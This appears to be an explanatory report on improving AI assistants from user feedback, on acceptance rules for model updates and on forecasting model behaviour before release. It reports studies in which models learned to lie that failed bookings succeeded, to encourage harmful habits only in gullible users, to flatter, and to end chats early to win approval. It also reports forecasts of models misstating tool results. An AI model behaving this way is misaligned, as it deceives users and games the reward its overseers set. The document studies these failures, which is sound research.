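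The preset personalities are also a different kind of change from moving the default. Like the catapult team, OpenAI had changed how the system worked as well as where it was aimed. Suppose half of users want a tone one unit warmer than the default and the other half want it one unit cooler. The average squared gap is 1. If the developer makes the default one unit warmer, the first group's gap falls to 0, but the other group's grows to two units, and the average squared gap rises to 2. No single tone can bring the average below 1, but two presets can bring it to 0 for users who find and choose the right one.

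The history since August 2025 therefore looks more like ordinary redesign than over-correction, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's notes describe the changes the company intended but don't measure how warm each version was. Some of the phrasing it removed in March may also have been a side effect of its earlier changes to the tone.

Someone could check this by asking people to rate the warmth of each version's answers to the same saved questions, without telling them which version wrote each answer. Developers can still run the original GPT-5, although its answers may differ from those that ChatGPT users saw.

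## Are users' reactions a reliable teacher?

Tone is partly a matter of taste, so users are the right people to say whether ChatGPT sounds too cold. But a customer's reaction can be a poor guide to whether she is owed a refund, which is not a matter of taste.

Reactions can mislead in four ways. They are noisy, because customers may press the wrong button or rate a correct answer badly because they are having a bad day. Few customers react, and those who do may differ from the rest. Customers also reward answers that please them, so the man who dropped his toaster would give his refund a thumbs-up whether or not he was owed it. And customers may not know whether the assistant succeeded, for example when it promises a refund that it never sends. As with complaints, averaging reduces only the noise.

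### Who leaves a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often 372 programmers rated Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The programmers could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they did so on only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think people have little motivation to interrupt their work to rate answers. At that 2% rate, our kitchen shop would get about six rated conversations a week.

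How often users rate responses depends on the product. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a research chatbot whose users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. People who try a research chatbot are probably more willing to rate it than programmers in the middle of a job, but 69% of the chatbot's users still never rated anything.

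Users who rate a chatbot aren't always right. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that paid workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Some of the disagreement is probably a difference of taste.

A skewed group of raters can distort the results more than noise does. Suppose the shop's assistant satisfies 80% of its customers. If 1% of the satisfied customers leave a thumbs-up and 5% of the others leave a thumbs-down, then 10,000 conversations produce 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and the assistant appears to fail more often than it succeeds. The shop could tolerate this distortion if it stayed the same, because the shop only needs to compare versions. But a sale that brings in customers who are more patient could raise the ratings without any change to the assistant.

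### Rewarding what pleases

Meta ran an unusually direct test of training on users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its chatbot to get more of the heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing.

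The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward signal alongside signals for helpfulness and safety. Hearts had a weight of 0.1 in their "moderate" candidate and 0.3 in their "aggressive" candidate, while helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 in both.

In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate candidate received 9.7% more hearts than a version trained without the heart signal, and the aggressive one received 28% more. But their helpfulness scores, which came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, fell by about 4% and 16%. Both candidates became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

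They also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the aggressive candidate, which began ending conversations before users had finished. In one example, a chatbot trained this way answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

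The model that predicted hearts also distinguished poorly between true and false answers, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals because people rarely reward a refusal. OpenAI had also added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Several experiments have since measured how much people reward sycophancy. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to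 say their choice gave the most useful advice.

People can also give lower ratings to an assistant that is more accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then challenged its answers repeatedly. When told to put accuracy first, the model still had the right answer to 81.9% of the questions at the end, compared with 59.6% when it had no special instructions and 8.7% when told to flatter strongly.

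Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions. On average, participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful. In a separate study, 198 people used the same versions to improve their emails, and the final emails were about equally good across versions.

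The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong ones. The instructions also changed the model's manner, so people may have disliked how it disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself. Someone who wants honest answers that people also like should therefore test a warmer way of disagreeing before giving up on that goal.

Users' approval of flattery also has limits. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the strongly flattering version no higher than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated supportive answers higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the support became excessive. Complaints may therefore stop an assistant from becoming absurdly flattering but leave it more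 agreeable than is good for its users.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude for cases in which it might distort a user's beliefs or take over a personal decision, for example by scripting messages to a partner. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations contained a severe case. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of the problem received a thumbs-up more often than the rest. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". If a user gives a thumbs-up when the draft appears, the rating can't reflect regret that comes later.

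### Users who are easily influenced

Two years before that study of real conversations, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training a model on users' approval can lead it to manipulate and deceive them. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

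In one test, the assistant tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of travelling.

In another test, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when these easily influenced users made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

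So few users can have this effect when the chatbot can treat them differently from the rest. If it had to treat 100 users alike, encouraging a harmful habit would please two of them and displease 98. But if it can identify those two from the conversation, it can encourage only them and lose no approval from the others. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, though Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on that hint.

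A company could easily miss the problem, because the average rating goes up and most users see nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with such users making up 2% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking test the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

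These experiments show what this kind of training can do, but not how often it does so in products. No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. Companies also combine user ratings with other reward signals, as Meta did.

### A small model that learns every night

An assistant can learn the wrong thing from users who are only being polite, even if it manipulates no one. Kongsilp studied this in *Learning through Discernment* (preprint, November 2026) by letting very small Qwen3 models learn from their own work in 127 runs, some of which simulated a year.

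In most of the runs, a model with 0.6 billion weights worked in a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. It attempted 30 shopping requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts the model should learn from. Overnight training on those attempts adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. The model was regularly tested on 50 shopping tasks that it never trained on, and scored from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests.

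The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days, with five runs for each.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 14 |

The model that judged itself did well at first, averaging 55 on day 7, but every run's score had fallen by day 14. One run crashed early, and with only four left, the final score of 27 wasn't reliably better than the 14 for no learning. Access to the user's words didn't help. With explicit verdicts, no failure was marked as a success, but each run produced at most seven lessons. Three of the runs with explicit verdicts reached scores between 54 and 61, and the other two hardly improved.

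Kongsilp then ran a year-long simulation of the self-judging model that also received the user's reactions. The average score across five runs rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and never recovered. By the end of the year it was 5, and three of the runs scored 0. A single run that learned from the true outcome scored 61 on the last day.

New training may have overwritten old skills. Kongsilp tried four designs for the added weights, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and the scores still fell. Another possible cause is that 17% to 47% of the examples the self-judging models learned from were failed attempts, but among these models, the runs with more failures in their training data didn't clearly do worse. The self-judging models also trained on second attempts at tasks they judged they had failed. The true-outcome model never did, so the comparison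 doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

### Polite give-ups

The next experiments used a separate small model to interpret users' reactions. It received the request and what the user did and said next, but not whether the purchase was right. Nightly training didn't change this model, so its criteria stayed the same as the shopping model changed. The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly, and four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14.

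Kongsilp then made the users behave more like people, who may thank an assistant for trying or leave without complaining. With a second version of the reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and stayed there. In each of those three, the reader had counted one to three polite give-ups as successes. For example, it gave its highest score to a conversation in which a user asked for a pair of men's loafers, the assistant bought nothing, and the user left after writing "thank you so much for trying to help me".

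A few lessons could do so much damage because the models had hardly any others. A model that relied on the reader had at most six lessons on its first night, so a single failure could make up much of its training. Once a model had learned not to buy anything, it produced few successes to learn from. Across 20 runs with the three versions of the reader, seven models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less. None of the other 13 collapsed in this way.

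A third, stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and scored the reaction only if they had. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. This comparison isn't an independent test, because Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second fail and put a nearly identical give-up into its instructions.

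With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome runs' 63. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than a model judging itself. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with at least 20 for the true-outcome models. Having too few lessons may have caused the decline, but models in the earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

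### Thanks for work that wasn't done

The shopping users knew whether they had received the right product. Kongsilp also tested the stricter reader in simulated customer service, where customers can't see the database in which the agent changes bookings and orders. The customers sincerely thanked the agent even after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved as lessons were failures.

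A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4% after 30 days of these lessons. Misplaced thanks were only part of the problem, because the model that learned from the true outcome also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of that model's lessons came from airline customers, and it improved on airline tasks but got worse at phone support, which it never practised. Among the 0.6-billion-weight models, those that learned from customers' reactions finished at 15%, slightly ahead of the 13% for those that learned from the true outcome.

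Users' thanks were more misleading because the agents rarely succeeded. Before any training, the reader approved half of the retail conversations in which the agent had succeeded and only 6% of those in which it had failed. But the smallest model solved just 5% of retail tasks. In 1,000 conversations, it would get 25 approvals for its 50 successes and 57 for its 950 failures, so about 70% of the conversations it learned from would be failures. If an agent solved 80% of the tasks, the same reader would approve 400 successes and 12 failures, so only about 3% of those it learned from would be failures. Users' reactions are therefore much safer to learn from when the agent already solves most of its tasks.

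Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually finished with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81 (−1 would mean an exactly reversed order), or −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model has little except failures to learn from. The first night's results are better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level.

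The study has a single author, whose company paid for it, and all its users were simulated. The shopping task also limits how far the results apply. The model bought something in 19% of exam tasks at the start and in 99% after 14 days of learning from the true outcome. The purchases didn't get better, scoring 67 on average before the training and 63 after it. Nearly all the model had learned was to finish the purchase instead of browsing until its time ran out. A commercial assistant can already do that, so a few bad lessons may well do it less damage.

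### Feedback in bad faith

Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages. Research from 2025 found that a single user's votes could plant lasting changes in a model trained on feedback.

One person can skew the feedback more easily when few users leave ratings. If the kitchen shop gets six rated conversations a week, someone who has six more and rates them all provides half of its feedback. The shop can limit how much any one customer counts, but this won't stop someone with many accounts.

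### When feedback improves a product

People who favour learning from users argue that reactions become useful once a developer has combined many of them, filtered out the doubtful ones and compared the rest with what happened afterwards.

Rare and noisy reactions can, when combined, give a good forecast of how users will react to a new version of a chatbot, as Meta found with hearts. Han and colleagues used their prediction model to score ten earlier versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in A/B tests. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later. But the forecast covered only hearts, and Han and colleagues recommend checking helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety separately before a release.

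Developers can also look for feedback in users' messages, not just in their ratings. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each of two public collections and found feedback in users' own words in 454 of one set and 485 of the other. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect positive or negative feeling in programmers' messages. It detected feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a rating, and its labels matched human judgement 75% of the time. This gives developers many more reactions to study, but the users who politely gave up show how badly automatic reading can go wrong when a system learns from every reaction. Nam and colleagues suggest using the method mainly to find conversations worth investigating, and warn that a user may be happy with an answer that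 is subtly wrong.

A company can also ask a chosen group for feedback instead of waiting for volunteers. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations. However, these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and few customers would accept so many requests for feedback about an everyday product.

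Some products improve on their chosen measure when they learn directly from what people do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training a video recommendation system. In live A/B tests, training on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, and training on a reward model's scores raised it by 0.54%. The report also argues that real behaviour is harder to game than a reward model. As with the clicks on Taobao, more watch time doesn't show that people were better off.

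Feedback is most trustworthy when the user can check the result soon and a separate record confirms it. Cursor's measure of whether code stays in a project comes closer to meeting these conditions than a thumbs-up does, though it misses hidden flaws. Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions such as returns and cancellations, because people don't do these out of politeness.

The kitchen shop could do this by waiting before it counts a reaction. When the kettle owner gives her refund a thumbs-up, the shop would count the conversation as a success only after the money had reached her and warehouse staff had confirmed that the kettle was faulty. With the same check, the shop would record the toaster owner's conversation as an error despite the thumbs-up. The check works only for refunds that the assistant approves. After a wrong refusal, no parcel comes back for warehouse staff to inspect,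 so somebody has to read a sample of the refusals.

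## When is a tested change good enough to release?

Once the kitchen shop has results it can trust, it needs an acceptance rule, which is the condition a candidate must meet to replace the incumbent. The simplest rule is to run both versions on a set of test cases and release the candidate if its average score is higher. Developers of agents that revise themselves often use this rule, but a higher average can hide cases where the candidate does worse, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

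### What an average score hides

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained a language model on medical questions and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers there switched between right and wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 4.4% of the answers went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Someone who saw only the average would miss these new errors, about one for every 30 questions.

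Luck tends to inflate the winning score when a developer tests several candidates and picks the best. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose the shop's employee drafts ten new prompts, and each, like the current one, has an 80% chance of handling any conversation correctly. On a test of 60 conversations, most versions will score within about five points of 80%, but the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. With a hundred drafts, the best would score about 92%. Whichever draft the shop releases will still handle about 80% of customers' conversations correctly.

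### Counting wins and regressions

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a case-by-case comparison. Its agents follow a written skill document, and a separate program keeps proposing edits to it. To test each edit, the researchers run the agent on the same cases with the old and new documents. A case is a win if the agent solves it only with the new document, and a regression if it solves it only with the old one. All other cases are ties, which SAGE ignores because they give no reason to prefer either version.

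Under the average-score rule, an edit that fixed 21 cases and broke 20 would pass. SAGE instead tests how easily chance could have produced the result. If the edit made no difference overall, each version would have an even chance of winning any case on which they disagree. If they disagreed on eight cases, the probability that the new version would win all eight is (1/2)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.4%.

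Now suppose the new version wins five and loses three. If each result were a coin toss, eight tosses could give five wins in 56 ways, six in 28, seven in 8 and eight in 1. The probability of at least five wins is (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 93/256, or about 36%. The average-score rule would accept both edits, but SAGE would accept only the one with eight wins, given the usual 5% limit.

SAGE can also give regressions more weight than wins, on the principle of doing no harm. If one regression cancels out λ wins, an edit with no real benefit would win λ/(1 + λ) of the disagreements, so SAGE uses that figure instead of 1/2. With λ = 2, the figure is 2/3. An edit with eight wins and no regressions then passes, because the probability of that result is (2/3)<sup>8</sup>, or 3.9%, but an edit with only seven wins (5.9%) does not. A single regression raises the number of wins needed from 5 to 7 with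 equal weights, and from 8 to 12 with λ = 2. SAGE also rejects any edit that breaks more than a set share of the cases the old version solved.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the average-score rule using four openly available models and five sets of tasks. The same program proposed the edits under both rules. The results below are for DeepSeek-V4. The regression rate is the share of already solved cases that an accepted edit breaks.

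| Tasks | Regression rate, average-score rule | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, average-score rule | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0% | 34.15 | 48.78 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0% | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 72.92 |

The regression rate fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and tasks and stayed the same in one. A rule that rejected every edit would have a regression rate of zero, so the final scores are better evidence that SAGE let useful edits through. They rose in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. The case-by-case comparison without the statistical test accounted for 6.2 of those points. Wang and colleagues report one score for each combination and no margin of error, so some of the smaller gains may be noise.

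SAGE limits the chance that a useless edit passes by luck, but only for one edit at a time. If a program proposes 20 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). SAGE also reuses the same cases for every edit, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't control the chance of error across a series of edits. SAGE works only for results that are either right or wrong, so the shop couldn't use it to compare how friendly two versions sound.

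Another kind of rule is based on whether a change affected only what it was meant to affect. In Usama and Qadir's method, the developer declares before training which inputs an update should affect, then runs the old and new versions on ordinary traffic and counts the decisions that changed for other inputs. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the shop could use it to check that a refund fix hadn't changed the answers to delivery questions.

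Most updates did badly on this test. When Usama and Qadir trained models on one subject or policy by adjusting a small set of added weights, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. Training the candidate to copy the incumbent's decisions on other inputs helped a great deal, and some updates then met a 5% limit on outside changes. Confirming that they met it took a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. The method suits decisions, such as whether to give a refund, but not open-ended chat. In chat, processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies, and no update passed.

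### Weighing the changes that get through

Any practical rule will accept some harmful changes and reject some helpful ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give the condition under which accepted changes do more good than harm on average:

p × a × G > (1 − p) × b × L

Here p is the share of proposals that help, a is the share of helpful proposals that the rule accepts, and G is their mean gain. The share of harmful proposals that the rule accepts is b, and L is their mean loss.

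Suppose 40% of the shop's proposed changes raise the share of good answers by 2 points on average, and the rest lower it by 4. The shop's one test passes 85% of the helpful changes and 40% of the harmful ones. The gain per proposal is 0.4 × 0.85 × 2 = 0.68 points, and the loss is 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.96 points. The condition fails, so the shop would do better to change nothing.

The shop then adds a second test that is as good as the first and whose errors are independent of the first test's. A harmful change now has a 16% chance of passing both (0.4 × 0.4), and a helpful one has a 72% chance. The gain falls to 0.58 points, but the loss falls further, to 0.38, so the condition holds.

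If the new test passes exactly the same harmful changes as the old one, the loss stays at 0.96 points and the condition still fails. This could easily happen at the shop. Its 40 short test cases all include how the product broke, so another 40 written by the same employee would probably also have no customer who leaves that out.

Cheng and colleagues found such an overlap in their experiments. Their agent repairs faulty programs over 12 rounds and may add a short written skill in each round. A strict rule checks each new skill with example tests that the agent can see, private tests that it can't see, and checks on how a program's outputs relate to one another. Over 27 runs, the private tests alone would have led to the same decision as the full rule all 324 times.

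A strict rule can also do more harm than good. In these 27 runs, the agent used each skill only on the kind of task it came from. The researchers counted an accepted skill as harmful if it lowered the agent's score on a separate set of hidden tests.

| Rule | Skills accepted | Harmful | Score on final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 0.764 |
| Strict rule | 63 | 0 | 0.862 |
| Accept if the average on visible tests rises and earlier tasks don't suffer | 287 | 11 | 0.953 |

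The looser rule let 11 harmful skills through but still produced a much better agent than the strict rule. Accepting every proposal also beat the strict rule on the final tests, although 20 of its 27 runs included at least one harmful skill. Evidently, most proposals helped and the harmful ones did little lasting damage. A developer might still prefer the strict rule if a temporary drop in performance could hurt somebody.

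The results were very different in eight earlier runs in which the agent used its latest skill on every task. The strict rule accepted one skill in each run, and six of the eight skills made the agent worse overall. Each skill came from the first kind of task the agent met, which was also the only kind available for testing it. It improved the agent's performance on that kind of task but worsened it on several others. In these runs, every rule that accepted changes had a lower average score over the whole run than never updating.

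### Small losses that add up

An acceptance rule often lets a new version be slightly worse than the current one, because a small loss may be worth accepting for a simpler or cheaper system and because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. If each version is allowed to score one point lower than the last, ten versions could each pass and together lose ten points. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when they test each new drug against the latest approved one and require only that it isn't much worse.

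Feng and colleagues argue that the danger is greater for software because developers can change it so easily. They simulated a medical test whose maker kept proposing new versions. A version was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lost no more than five percentage points on the other. In one simulation, each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each change was acceptable, but two in a row left the test worse on both measures. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

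| Approval policy | Final specificity, proposals slowly get worse | Final specificity, proposals improve and then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Sensitivity was within half a point of these figures. Comparing each candidate only with the latest version allowed bio-creep, and comparing it only with the first version let later improvements be lost. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems.

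That last policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals, which Feng and colleagues set at no more than 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Each new test uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. A variant also increases the allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark, so that a maker with a good record can get changes approved faster.

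This caution slows down good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose every proposal was four points better on both measures, specificity averaged 75.3% over the period under the cautious policy, 77.0% when each proposal was compared with the latest version, and 79.0% when everything was approved. They conclude that the cautious policy and its variant can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years while an automatic policy approves quick changes in between.

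The policy also assumes that a version that is better now will stay better. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, as a model tuned to winter illnesses might in January. The cautious policy approved some of them and ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the first version.

To handle changing conditions, Feng later proposed running several approval policies at once, including one that always abstains. The method gives more weight to policies whose chosen versions have recently made fewer errors. Because it can always abstain, its average loss stays below the penalty for abstaining plus a small margin, as long as conditions don't change faster than an assumed limit.

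Feng tested the method on ten years of intensive care records, using a model that predicts which patients will die in hospital. Approving every retrained version without a test gave an average loss of 0.075, the lowest of any policy. Feng's method learned to approve nearly everything and came close, at about 0.08. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, where the model predicted star ratings, repeated testing did best and Feng's method again came close. This makes the method useful, since nobody could have known beforehand which policy would do best on each dataset.

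### How many conversations a live trial needs

The case-by-case comparison is harder to make with real customers, because someone in an A/B test talks to only one version. Suppose 1% of the incumbent's answers are bad and the candidate would raise this to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.002² ≈ 43,000 conversations

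The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much results vary within each group, and 0.002 is the difference to detect.

At 300 conversations a week, the kitchen shop would need about five and a half years to collect enough conversations. A service with ten million conversations a day would need about ten hours, with 1% of its traffic in each group. The number of conversations needed depends most on the size of the difference to be detected. Detecting a rise to 2% takes about 2,300 conversations per group, while detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 163,000.

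A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe. Even with 43,000 conversations per group, the trial would miss the rise one time in five. Checking the results early increases the chance of a false alarm. If a team checks five times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant difference, that chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Usama and Qadir use tests that remain valid however often a team checks the results.

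Replaying the same cases on both versions takes far less data. If the candidate fixes 0.1% of cases and breaks 0.3%, the same net rise of 0.2 points, about 7,800 cases would be enough. If each case ends in a decision to refund or refuse, a program can find the cases where the versions disagree, and staff need to read only those, about 30 in all. The shop could collect 7,800 conversations in six months, but a replay would have the same weaknesses as the shop's earlier test of its refund fixes.

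### A rule that mostly rejected noise

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that part of their rule for accepting changes made little difference. They studied an agent that handles returns and exchanges for simulated shoppers. A second agent reviewed the first agent's failures and proposed patches to its memory. A patch first had to fix the failure that prompted it, then avoid doing too much damage on a development set of 10 to 14 other tasks.

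The development set was too small to show reliably whether a patch helped. When the researchers ran an unchanged memory twice, the difference between the two runs had a margin of about 12 points in either direction. Rerunning it also "broke" 25.9% of the tasks it had previously solved at every attempt. The rule rejected 18 patches, but the researchers could not distinguish any of their development-set results from no change. Three of the rejected versions later did clearly better than the original memory on 86 tasks that the patching agent had never seen.

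Yu and colleagues then reran the process without enforcing the development-set check. The process accepted three patches, two of which the check would have rejected for apparent losses of 10.4 and 6.2 points. On the 86 unseen tasks, the agent scored between 14.5 and 18 points higher after each patch than with the original memory.

In a run with the check on, the score on those tasks rose from 54.1% to 71.5% after two accepted updates, then fell to 63.4% by the end. That fall is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the check may have accepted a harmful patch as well as rejecting useful ones.

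The researchers also found that accepted updates broke 9.5% of the development tasks that the agent had reliably solved, compared with 25.9% when they reran the agent with the same memory. They take this as a sign that accepted updates preserve existing abilities. But the check accepted those updates partly because they did well on these same tasks, so the optimizer's curse could explain some of the difference.

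These results contradict SAGE less than they seem to. With only 12 cases, SAGE would have required at least five wins and no regressions, so it would also have rejected nearly everything. A strict rule is useful only if the test is large enough for a good change to pass.

The proposals also differed. Every patch that Yu and colleagues accepted had already fixed a real failure, even in the run without the development-set check, so p in the gain-and-loss condition was probably high. Their agent also received a skill only when it was about to take the relevant action, which limited the damage a bad skill could do. In SAGE's experiments, each edit changed a document that the agent used for every task. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that looser rules did well only when each skill was used only for its own kind of task.

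Three patches are also too few to show whether small losses add up. Feng and colleagues simulated slow decline over 200 time steps, and the policy that allowed bio-creep approved about nine updates.

The kitchen shop's refund fix resembles the patches that did well without the check. The employee found the cause before she wrote the fix, it applies only to products that fail after day 30, and she can remove it in minutes. The shop could reasonably release it after testing it on a few dozen cases and carefully reading every answer that changed. If the shop let a program rewrite the whole prompt every night, a bad version would soon pass the same few dozen cases by luck.

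## Do tests before release foresee what users will meet?

The kitchen shop can't learn much from a few dozen test cases about conversations unlike any of them. None of its 200 old refund conversations, for example, involved a customer with a gift and no order number. Large developers have a similar problem. They often test a model on difficult or malicious prompts, which can show how it responds to those prompts but not how often ordinary users will meet any faults the tests reveal. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to estimate that frequency and checked its forecasts against what happened after release.

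### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces Deployment Simulation, a much larger version of the shop's replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and replace the old model's answer with a new one from the candidate.

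An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A language model then checks each answer for every behaviour on a fixed list. The share of answers showing a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the researchers run the same checks on its answers to users and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business customers and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviours on the list, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working on it in the background.

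For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts in a public archive so that they couldn't quietly adjust them to fit the results. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main comparison uses the April forecasts, which came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding on the release. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

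### How close the forecasts came

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or about 7 per 100,000. The worst errors were roughly tenfold or more. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show how much accuracy varied.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
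|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presents made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that made-up facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

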